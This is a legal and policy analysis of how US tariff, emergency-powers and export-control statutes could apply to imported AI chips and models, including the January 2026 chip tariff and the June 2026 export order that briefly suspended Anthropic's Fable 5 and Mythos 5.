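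Import licences have a long history too, since the fees in *Algonquin* were charges for licences to import oil. A ban has some precedent. President Carter used Section 232 to stop oil imports from Iran in 1979, and President Reagan used it to stop imports of Libyan crude in 1982. The Supreme Court never reviewed either ban. The statute's definitions offer a little extra support, because in the U.S. Code the term "duty or other import restriction" includes a prohibition. But that term appears in the part of Section 232 that stops the president from lowering import barriers when doing so would endanger security, not in the clause about adjusting imports.

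A president could probably ban AI chips from a particular country, and perhaps from all countries. A complete ban would be hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's finding that the United States can't make enough chips, because it would affect American developers in the same way as a halt in foreign deliveries. But courts rarely question that kind of judgment, so the main obstacle would be the damage the ban would do.

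The government might also try to use import licences to control what developers do, for example by admitting chips only for companies that agree to test their models before release. *Duncan* suggests that a court would object, because a condition on how a company trains a model years later would regulate domestic activity. The January tariff already depends on how the buyer will use the chip, but it still distinguishes between imports by where they go. Licence conditions could also apply only to new imports, since a chip that has cleared customs and is in use in the United States is no longer an import that Section 232 allows the government to adjust.

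### The January proclamation

Proclamation 11002 gives the president's reasons for the chip tariff, most of which concern chips in general. It lists radar, missile guidance and all 16 sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure as users of semiconductors. On AI, Commerce found that imports for data centers threaten national security when they do "not contribute to the buildout of the United States technology supply chain".

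The administration wants more chip factories at home, but it also wants American data centers to keep growing, which for now requires imported chips. The Commerce Department therefore proposed two phases. It would start with a 25 percent tariff on a "very narrow category" of chips while trade officials negotiated with other governments. After those talks, it would impose a "significant" tariff on a much broader range of semiconductors, with relief for companies investing in American production. The president agreed, and the narrow tariff took effect on January 15.

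He told officials to report on the negotiations within 90 days, by April 14. He also asked Commerce to update him by July 1 on the market for data-center chips so he could decide whether to change the tariff.

### Which chips pay

The tariff depends on two numbers. One is total processing performance (TPP), a measure borrowed from the export-control rules. It is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on:

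TPP = peak speed × bit length

Where a chip is faster at lower precision, the highest product counts. The other number is memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can exchange with its memory each second. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection, a chip falls under the tariff if both numbers fit one of these pairs:

- TPP above 14,000 and below 17,500, with bandwidth above 4,500 and below 5,000 gigabytes per second
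- TPP above 20,800 and below 21,100, with bandwidth above 5,800 and below 6,200 gigabytes per second

Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, which puts it inside the range. The same calculation for other chips, using their makers' published specifications, gives these results:

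| Chip | TPP | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | No, bandwidth too low |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 10,700 | 2,900 | No, both too low |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 20,100 | 4,900 | No, TPP falls between the ranges |
| Google TPU, seventh generation | 36,900 | 7,400 | No, both too high |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No, both too high |

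Nvidia's newer Rubin chips exceed the limits by even more. A tariff meant to reduce dependence on foreign AI chips would be unlikely to exempt the fastest ones while taxing a model from 2024. The ranges make sense only as a description of the H200 and the MI325X, the two chips the president had agreed to let China buy. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, reaches the same conclusion.

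A server containing a covered chip is also subject to the tariff if it enters under one of three customs codes for computer processing units and their parts.

### The exemption for data centers

An H200 is exempt from the tariff if it is for use in a US data center, which Customs defines as a facility needing more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load dedicated to AI training, inference (running a finished model), simulation or making synthetic data. An H200 uses 700 watts by itself, or perhaps 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, so a 100-megawatt site would hold about 70,000 of them. Frontier developers build data centers that large or larger, but most companies with their own data centers don't.

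Smaller buyers can use other exemptions, which cover repairs, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, factory equipment and the public sector. Customs' definition of research covers almost any systematic development of a product. A startup is roughly a company with less than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232*. The Commerce Secretary can add more exemptions. White & Case found that the instructions didn't specify how an importer should prove that an exemption applies, although customs normally wants documents showing the actual use.

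Some domestic buyers seem to qualify for none of the exemptions. For example, a large bank that put new H200s in a 20-megawatt data center to answer customers' questions would not qualify unless the Secretary made an exemption for it.

By 2026 American data centers were buying mostly Blackwells and other chips outside the tariff's technical ranges, which are not taxed wherever they go. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, found that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with almost no tariff paid, but overstates the data-center exemption's effect by attributing this to it. Ending the exemption alone would barely affect frontier developers. To tax their chips, the president would also have to widen the technical ranges.

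### The fee on chips for China

In December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received a 25 percent share. AMD could do the same with similar chips. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and could go straight to China, so the government needed a way to collect its share.

The US government combined two rules to charge a 25 percent tariff on some foreign-made chips bound for China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security previously presumed that it would refuse licences to sell these chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed that policy for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau now decides case by case, provided that an independent American laboratory first tests a sample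 from each shipment in the United States. The chips must therefore enter the country, where they are subject to the Section 232 tariff.

Suppose a shipment of chips bound for China has a customs value of $100 million. The importer pays $25 million when it arrives, has samples tested, and sends the chips on. Importers that re-export goods can usually reclaim nearly all of the duty through a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules out drawback for this tariff, so the government keeps the $25 million.

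The export rule also caps total shipments of a chip model to China at half of what the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States. Sales to China must not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from them, and the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The US has approved far more AI chips for sale to China than companies have shipped. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, cites House committee figures showing that Commerce approved 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million requested. To ship them all under the 50 percent limit, Nvidia and AMD would need to have sold about 1.76 million of the same models to American customers. In July a Commerce official testified that there had been "very few" shipments.

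Nvidia then booked $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in the three months to October, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. If the customs value was close to the sale price, the tariff on those chips was roughly $600 million. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, even those with approval, so the tariff on H200s bound for China is probably raising very little money for now. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no data-center computing revenue from China.

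### Whether the fee is legal

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service found three legal problems with the arrangement but did not predict how a court would rule on any of them.

One question is whether the tariff adjusts imports at all. Opponents can say that its purpose is to charge for permission to export. The chips would not come to the United States without the testing requirement, and taxing them does nothing about the shortage of American factories that Commerce described. A broadly similar deal with Nvidia also became public in August 2025, four months before Commerce finished its report. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the government might be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs" instead of the reverse.

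Defenders can answer that the tariff might also apply to some chips for American use, and that a manufacturer could avoid it by making the chips in the United States. The second argument is weak for now, because a die fabricated in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan is an import when it returns. Defenders can also point out that courts tend to defer to presidents on trade. That tendency may weaken after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

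The Export Control Reform Act raises a separate problem because it forbids charging a fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. Opponents can argue that this covers a fee collected under another law, especially when the government issued the tariff and the licence rule within a day of each other. Defenders can reply that the tariff is formally independent of the licence, because a chip made in America could go to China with a licence and no tariff. No court appears to have interpreted the ban on fees. The Congressional Research Service found that the export rule doesn't address the fee, and the charge comes only from the tariff. This contradicts a Business Today report that the rule itself requires the 25 percent payment, which would make the case against it much easier.

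The 25 percent charge could also conflict with the Constitution's Export Clause, which forbids taxes and duties on goods exported from any state. The Supreme Court has applied the ban to indirect taxes too, striking down a tax on export shipping documents in 1901 and taxes on insurance for export cargo in 1915 and 1996. It does allow general taxes that happen to fall on exporters, such as a tax on a company's whole income, and fees that pay for a government service. The charge would be hard to justify as a service fee because it rises with the value of the chips, and testing an expensive chip doesn't cost the government more.

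The defence against the Export Clause objection is that the government taxes the chips when they are imported. Opponents would answer that the chips are imported only to be re-exported. Of the three problems, this is the most serious for the administration's long-term plans, because Congress could amend either statute but can't authorize an export tax.

All three disputes depend heavily on whether anyone pays the tariff on chips that stay in the country. If nobody does, the tariff looks like an export fee. The 100-megawatt threshold helps the defenders because it leaves at least a few domestic buyers, like the bank, liable to pay. But actual payments from those buyers would make the defence much stronger, and White & Case thought the tariff was unlikely to apply to chips that stay.

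The opponents seem to have the better argument, but a court may never hear it. A company selling H200s could sue, but if it won, the government might refuse its licences. In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders argued in a Delaware court that the government can't demand payment for an export licence, but they asked only to see company records. The Congressional Research Service concludes that if nobody with standing (the legal right to sue) brings a challenge, Congress's response may settle in practice what the president can do.

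### What Taiwan secured

Taiwan negotiated protection from the broader tariff before any such tariff existed, signing an investment memorandum with the United States in January 2026 and a trade agreement in February. Under the memorandum, the quantity of chips a Taiwanese company can import without Section 232 duties depends on how much capacity it builds in the United States.

Under the terms the US Commerce Department described in January, a company building a new American factory can import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity duty-free during the approved construction period. Once the factory is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. These tariff quotas limit only duty-free imports, so companies can import more than the allowance by paying a reduced rate on the excess.

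For a factory planned at 20,000 wafers a month, the allowance would be 50,000 wafers' worth of chips a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. Epoch AI's estimates imply that AI chips from the four big designers used about 34,000 advanced logic wafers a month worldwide in 2025. One large project's allowance could therefore cover a lot of AI chips, but it would also have to cover phone and laptop processors, and AI chip production is growing fast.

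When a company finishes its factory, the drop from 2.5 to 1.5 cuts its allowance for the imports it still needs by 40 percent, unless it starts another factory. This gives TSMC a reason to keep building, presumably by design, but it also rewards companies more for building a factory than for operating one.

A server containing TSMC's dies may arrive from Mexico with Foxconn as the importer. An allowance that belongs to TSMC would then help an AI developer only if the rules let it cover dies inside servers that another company imports. White & Case noted in January that the trade deals had not fully dealt with country of origin.

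South Korea has a weaker promise. In a joint statement in November 2025, the United States said it intended to give Korean chips terms no worse than those in any later deal covering at least as much chip trade as Korea's. The United States decides whether a later deal, such as Taiwan's, is large enough to count. This may matter less for AI chips than it seems, because much Korean HBM reaches the United States inside chip packages from Taiwan.

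### Where the broader tariff stands

In late November 2026, the narrow tariff was still the only Section 232 measure on semiconductors. Reuters reported on November 26, in The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*, that the broader chip tariffs had not been announced. Taiwan's economics ministry said the same that day, according to UDN's *美232半導體關稅？* (2026). The ministry added that since May the United States had been implementing other Section 232 concessions from the 2026 deals, including those on car parts and drones. This is modest evidence that the United States will honour the chip terms too.

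*What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that Commerce's update on data-center chips, due on July 1, had not appeared by August 27. The proclamation only requires Commerce to give the update to the president, so he may have received it privately. The 180-day negotiation period ended on July 13, but under *Transpacific* that probably doesn't stop him from widening the tariff. In 2025 he imposed tariffs on imported cars based on an investigation finished in 2019. He would need a new proclamation, though, because the current one only says that he may consider broader tariffs.

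On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration was still working on a "targeted" chip tariff, The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reports. Companies that produce in the United States would be exempt, while those that don't build there should expect to pay the tariff.

Other tariffs have so far not covered AI hardware. On November 25 the administration proposed new tariffs on 14 economies under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which deals with unfair foreign trade practices. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* reports that servers, chips and most chipmaking machines are exempt, though technology from China could be charged up to 10 percent more. The final decision is due by March 11, 2027.

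A broad tariff on AI hardware would be expensive. At a rate of 25 percent, importers would have owed about $36 billion over six months on the processing units that Hsiao counted. In June the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents companies such as Amazon and Google, estimated that applying the tariff to data centers would cost $90 billion a year and lead companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. These estimates are probably high, because the association's members would pay much of the cost, and they make sense only if the tariff also covered newer chips.

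A 25 percent tariff on all of a developer's hardware would cut what its budget could buy by 20 percent. If the tariff lasted for years, the developer would have about 20 percent less computing power than it had planned. When capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, that shortfall amounts to a delay of about three months, similar to the effect of a three-month halt in deliveries. A tariff is also much easier to manage than a halt, because a developer with enough money can pay it and still get the chips.

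## Emergency powers over foreign transactions

IEEPA reaches further than Section 232, which gives the president no power over a chip once it has cleared customs and is in use. If he declares an emergency over a foreign threat, IEEPA lets him freeze property and forbid its use. A president who wanted to use the foreign origin of chips to control AI training would probably try IEEPA first. It would probably let him ban chip imports, but it would not let him stop an American developer from training on chips it owns outright, even if every part of them came from Taiwan.

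### What the statute requires

The Supreme Court set out the conditions for using these powers in *Learning Resources*. The president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He must declare a national emergency over it. He may then act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise", but only to deal with that threat, and he must make a new declaration to deal with a different one.

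The statute lets the president investigate, block, regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit dealings in property, including acquiring, holding, using, transferring and importing it. Blocking property means freezing it. The owner keeps the title but can't sell, move or use it without a licence, usually from the Treasury. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order risks up to 20 years in prison.

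These powers apply only to property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Companies count as nationals. The United States doesn't formally recognize Taiwan as a state, but the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 extends American laws about foreign countries to it, so TSMC counts as a foreign national.

Congress also exempted some activities from IEEPA. The president can't use the law to regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import or export of "information or informational materials". The law also makes exceptions for humanitarian donations and travel.

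Congress deliberately limited IEEPA to transactions involving foreign interests. The older Trading with the Enemy Act had also come to cover purely domestic transactions, as Casey and colleagues recount, and President Roosevelt relied on it when he closed the country's banks in 1933. Even with IEEPA's narrower power, presidents had declared 69 emergencies under it by January 2024, of which 39 were still in force.

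### The tariff ruling

*Learning Resources* began as two lawsuits, brought by seven small businesses and twelve states, against tariffs the president had imposed under IEEPA. The tariffs were at least 10 percent on goods from every trading partner, and for a time the combined rate on most Chinese goods was 145 percent. The government's case depended on two words in the statute, "regulate" and "importation", which are separated by sixteen other words.

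Six justices rejected the government's reading of IEEPA. They reasoned that "regulate" doesn't ordinarily mean "tax", and the government could not name any other statute in which the power to regulate includes the power to tax. None of the other powers IEEPA lists involves raising revenue. IEEPA also covers "exportation", and the Constitution forbids export taxes, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.

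The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine, under which a court expects clear authorization from Congress before it lets the executive decide something of vast economic or political importance. Chief Justice Roberts, with Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the doctrine and saw no exception for emergency statutes or foreign affairs. Justice Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. Justice Kavanaugh, with Justices Thomas and Alito, argued in dissent that "regulate" naturally includes tariffs and that the statute was clear enough to satisfy the doctrine anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), only the parts of the opinion with six votes are binding, so the passages on major questions are not precedent.

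The ruling does little to protect chip importers from a ban. The government had argued that a president who can prohibit imports must be able to take the milder step of taxing them. The Court answered that a tariff is a different kind of power, and it did not narrow the word "prohibit". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reads the decision more broadly. It argues that the ruling is an obstacle to a hypothetical president who declares a climate emergency in 2029 and bans imports of petrol cars. But the statute explicitly lists the power to prohibit imports. A challenger would do better to argue that the foreign threat is a pretext, or to hope that more justices adopt the doctrine Roberts relied on.

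IEEPA is ordinarily used to issue blocking orders against foreign companies, and the decision doesn't affect those orders. It gives less support to orders aimed at Americans. All six justices in the majority described the listed powers as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American company training a model in Texas on its own chips is neither a foreign actor nor, in that activity, engaged in foreign commerce.

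The government would need the votes of all three dissenters and at least two of the other six justices to win a case about domestic training. It might not get even the dissenters' votes, because their dissent was about the meaning of "regulate", and a broad reading of that word doesn't create a foreign interest in a chip that has none.

### What counts as a foreign interest

IEEPA doesn't define "interest". Treasury regulations define it as an interest "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect", and courts have mostly accepted that definition.

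The Treasury froze the assets of an Illinois charity while investigating its suspected links to terrorism. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), the charity argued that it was an American corporation and owned all its assets. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that under the statute it matters who benefits from property, as well as who holds the legal title. A year later, in *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft*, the D.C. Circuit upheld a freeze on a Texas charity that the government accused of funding Hamas, even though Hamas had no legally enforceable claim to the money.

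Commercial cases show the limits. In *Centrifugal Casting Machine v. American Bank & Trust* (1992), an American manufacturer had received payment for machinery that Iraq had ordered. The payment came under a letter of credit, which is a bank's own promise to pay. The government argued that Iraq still had an interest in the money because of its contract for the machinery. The Tenth Circuit held that any claim Iraq might have against the manufacturer for breach of contract didn't give it an interest in the manufacturer's money.

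In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that cryptocurrency software that nobody could own, change or switch off was not "property" under IEEPA, so the Treasury could not sanction it. Chips are plainly property, so the ruling doesn't help their owners, but it does suggest that judges now feel free to interpret IEEPA's terms without deferring to the Treasury.

None of these decisions involved AI chips. They support the rule of thumb that courts will look beyond the documents for a foreigner who actually benefits from the property, but that a completed deal with a foreigner is not enough for the emergency powers to apply.

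### The tests applied to chips

An emergency declaration would be easy to defend in court because judges rarely question one. The Supreme Court decided the tariff case without asking whether decades of trade deficits are "unusual". The president had also found that those deficits "undermined critical supply chains", so the trade emergency might support a ban on chip imports without a new declaration.

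A foreign threat is harder to connect to training. A possible blockade of Taiwan is a foreign threat, but a dangerous model trained by an American company is mainly a domestic one, unless the president's concern is that foreigners will steal it or attack with it. The president's order must also deal with the threat he declared. In 2025 the Court of International Trade, the trial court for tariff cases, held that the drug-trafficking tariffs failed this test because they only put pressure on other governments. The higher courts decided the case on other grounds, so the point is still open. A ban on training with Taiwanese chips would be hard to justify as a response to a possible shortage of them, since it would idle the chips developers already have.

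If the president gets past those two tests, the result depends mostly on who has an interest in the chips:

| Chips | Does a foreigner have an interest? | What the president could probably do |
|---|---|---|
| On order from Taiwan | Yes, at least until the sale is complete | Ban the import, or allow it by licence |
| Imported and fully paid for | No, unless a foreign lender or investor has a claim on them | Nothing to the chips themselves |
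| Owned by a foreign investor | Yes | Freeze them or forbid their use |
| Rented from a foreign cloud company | Yes, in the chips and in the rental contract | Forbid the rental or set conditions on it |
| Used for a training run abroad | Usually, through the owner of the data center | Forbid an American developer to take part |

TSMC has an interest in chips ordered from Taiwan while it owns them, and in the contract until it is paid. The importer might object that Nvidia took ownership in Taiwan and is only importing its own goods. That argument would probably fail, because foreign packagers and server builders often have interests in the chips too, and presidents have for decades used IEEPA to ban imports by country of origin, including Russian oil in 2022, without checking who owned each cargo. In the tariff case, the Supreme Court treated presidential practice as relevant. Section 232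 would still be the clearer power for restricting chip imports.

**Chips imported and fully paid for.** The statute covers property in which a foreigner currently "has" an interest, and TSMC's interest in the chips ended when it sold them. *Centrifugal Casting* supports the chips' owner, because the foreign party in that case had no interest in what the American company had received, even though the contract was still in dispute. A foreign supplier that promises to repair faulty servers has an interest in the repair contract, which the president could regulate, but not in the processors.

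Companies often borrow to buy chips and pledge the chips as security. A Japanese bank with such a claim has an interest in the chips in the ordinary sense of the word, so IEEPA, read literally, would let the president shut down an American data center because of one foreign lender. The three justices who relied on the major questions doctrine seem very unlikely to accept that reading, and the developer could remove the problem by refinancing with an American bank.

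**Chips owned by a foreign investor.** If a foreign fund buys processors and puts them in an American data center, the foreign interest is obvious, and "use" is on the list of things the president can prohibit. Owning shares in a company is different, because shareholders don't own the company's assets. The Supreme Court relied on that basic rule in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), a case about another statute. If the large stake that Japan's SoftBank holds in OpenAI were enough to bring OpenAI's property under IEEPA, the law would cover almost every large listed company in the United States. The Treasury's practice is narrower, treating a company as blocked when blocked persons own at least half of it.

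The Constitution also limits freezes inside the country. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant before freezing the assets of an Oregon charity.

Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, rents computing to Microsoft from a site in New Jersey. A rental like this gives a foreign company an interest in the contract and, either directly or through an American subsidiary, in the chips. The text does not require that company to be the source of the threat, so a Dutch company qualifies as readily as a Chinese one. In practice, the president would gain little from ending such a contract. The customer could move the work to an American cloud company if it could find the capacity.

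IEEPA can apply to a training run abroad because it covers people and property under American jurisdiction, including an American developer wherever it works. The president could forbid that developer to pay a data center in Norway or Abu Dhabi, because the data center's foreign owner has an interest in the chips and in the contract. A foreign developer using its own chips in its own country is normally outside the statute, though export controls may apply to those chips.

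### Banning imports and forbidding use

An import ban would work like a halt in deliveries, so it would do nothing to stop a training run already under way.

The president could try to use the ban to make developers accept government testing of their models, by licensing imports only for those that agree. A developer could refuse and keep using the chips it already had. But if it had planned to grow as fast as the world's total computing capacity, after nine months it would have only half the capacity it had planned, and few frontier developers could keep refusing for long.

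This is probably the most that a president could get from the foreign origin of chips, but it would be legally vulnerable if the declared threat were dependence on Taiwan, because testing models does nothing to reduce that dependence. A condition that addresses the declared threat would be legally safer. For example, if the emergency were about foreign spies stealing models, the president could more plausibly require importers to secure their data centers.

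The government might also claim a power that isn't in the statute. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court found that IEEPA's text did not authorize the president to suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, but it upheld the suspension because Congress had long accepted presidents settling such claims. In *Learning Resources* the Court called that decision "exceedingly narrow". Congress has no comparable history of accepting presidential control over what American companies compute on their own machines.

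### The exceptions for communications and information

The exceptions would not protect a chip importer, because a processor is a good rather than a message. They matter for the data that goes into a training run and for what comes out of it.

The first attempt to ban TikTok is the best evidence of how strong the limits on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) are. In 2020 President Trump used the act against the app's Chinese owner, and the Commerce Department prohibited new downloads and several business services that kept the app running. The government argued that it was regulating commercial dealings, not videos. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the prohibitions because the act bars the president from regulating informational materials "directly or indirectly", and cutting off the services would have cut off the videos. Congress later passed a separate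 law about TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025.

An AI developer could use the same argument if the president tried to stop it from buying foreign training data or selling a chatbot's answers abroad. But the Institute for Law & AI regards it as unsettled whether the exceptions cover sending a trained model's weights (its parameters) overseas. Weights are information in some sense, but nobody reads them, and their value lies in running the model. The exception doesn't cover exports that certain nonproliferation and antiterrorism controls already restrict.

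### Why the ICTS rules miss most AI chips

The ICTS rules are based on IEEPA and the 2019 technology emergency, so they carry over the requirement of a foreign interest. They also set a narrower test, under which the Commerce Department can prohibit a transaction only if the technology comes from a person owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of a foreign adversary, and the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk.

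The original list of adversaries was China (including Hong Kong), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and the Maduro government of Venezuela. A processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan with memory from SK Hynix in South Korea has no link to any of them. American developers' dependence on Taiwan would not be enough for the Commerce Secretary to add it to the list, because the rules define an adversary as a government or person with a long-term pattern or serious instances of conduct significantly adverse to American security.

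Where there is such a link, the rules cover the installation and use of technology as well as its import. In 2024 Commerce used them to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States or updating copies already installed. In 2025 it issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars.

AI hardware could still come under the rules in a few ways. A server with Taiwanese processors may contain Chinese networking parts, and Commerce could order the networking parts removed. Samsung and SK Hynix make some of their memory in China through companies under Chinese jurisdiction, though they make their HBM in South Korea. Most importantly, if China took control of Taiwan, TSMC's factories there would come under an adversary's jurisdiction, and Commerce could then prohibit the same chips that American developers now rely on.

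### Could IEEPA support licensing of AI?

The Institute for Law & AI lists IEEPA among the more promising existing powers for overseeing frontier models. It suggests the government could create a partial licensing system by making certain transactions conditional on safety and security evaluations. For example, a foreign company might have to meet security standards before selling a model in the United States, and an American company might have to undergo an evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad.

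President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, used IEEPA to require checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Commerce proposed the detailed rule in January 2024. Cloud companies would have had to verify who their foreign customers were and report any that might be training a model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The rule relied on an emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama declared in 2015. It fits IEEPA well because the threat, the customer and the contract all have a foreign side. The institute notes that this use of IEEPA drew much less criticism than the order's use of the Defense Production Act. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

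Ball and Frazier (2026) are much more sceptical in *Kicking the Tires*, a Lawfare article responding to reports that the White House might require developers to submit models for government review. They dismiss IEEPA in a couple of sentences, arguing that using it would require a stretched interpretation that courts would probably reject. Ball had earlier helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, so he does not oppose everything the administration does.

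Ball and Frazier and the institute disagree less than they seem to, and can both be right. Ball and Frazier mean a rule requiring American companies to submit to review whether or not a foreigner is involved. The institute's examples are all cross-border cases, and it says that existing powers could not support a complete licensing system.

The institute's version might affect domestic training indirectly. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so an evaluation required for foreign customers would in effect cover the American product too, and a developer that refused would lose its foreign revenue. But the TikTok rulings would give the developer a good defence, and since *Learning Resources*, which was decided after the institute wrote, at least three justices are likely to ask for clearer language from Congress. A modest rule about foreign customers has a fair chance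 in court, but a system that used those customers as an excuse to license all training would probably fail.

The chip's origin does not matter in either version, because the foreign interest comes from the customer or the seller.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the government used export law, without declaring an emergency, to take an American company's models away from American users. The company, Anthropic, had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

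On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

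Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect without the usual rulemaking. The department had used the same kind of letter in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling certain chips to China and Russia. As authority for the Anthropic letter, it cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technologies, and a regulation about exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

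### Whether using a model is an export

Export rules can apply inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in California, the law treats that as an export to the foreigner's home country. The dispute is about whether letting someone use a model releases any technology.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether remote access to a model counts as an export. A user sends prompts and receives answers but never sees the weights or source code, and Commerce said in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control and were still on its website. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access,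 which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

Commerce's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, access may be almost as good as possession. The Harvard essay counters that, for ordinary software, the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States as a release, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to something like its source code.

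Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more favorable to the government. He thinks the legal framework is plausible on its face, and strongest for the weights. He also suggests that some answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary for a cyberattack tool. But this would justify blocking only the dangerous answers. To justify blocking all of them, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about that. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described the flaw as making a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said that weaker models already on the market could find the same vulnerabilities.

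The order's breadth was another problem. The military-intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, so a Canadian programmer and a Russian officer both needed a licence.

### Why not IEEPA?

The Harvard essay concludes that IEEPA would have been a weaker basis. In its favor, IEEPA's powers go well beyond exports, and American sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. But the informational-materials exception would have been an immediate obstacle, and the 2019 technology emergency concerns what comes into the country from foreign adversaries, while Anthropic was sending answers out. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

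Export law also appealed to the government because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge a federal agency. Challengers to those decisions have to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it acted arbitrarily.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers, tried this within two weeks, suing on June 23. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that some of Legion's developers are Canadians working in Canada, and that the company called the loss of Fable an "existential" harm. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Legion argued that no statute, including IEEPA, could support the directive,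 and it relied on the major questions doctrine. Relying on that doctrine was sensible but optimistic, since only three justices had applied it to IEEPA in February.

### How it ended

Commerce began easing the controls before any judge ruled. On June 26 it let Anthropic provide Mythos to a group of trusted partners and their foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On June 30 the department withdrew the controls on both Mythos and Fable. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed this to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Users regained access to Fable the next day.

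In return, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and a share of its computing for government research. Ball and Frazier had argued in May that the president could not force developers into such an arrangement and would need their consent, which Anthropic gave while its main product was switched off.

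Legion then dropped its lawsuit, so no court decided whether using a model can be an export. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, confirms that Legion dropped the suit.

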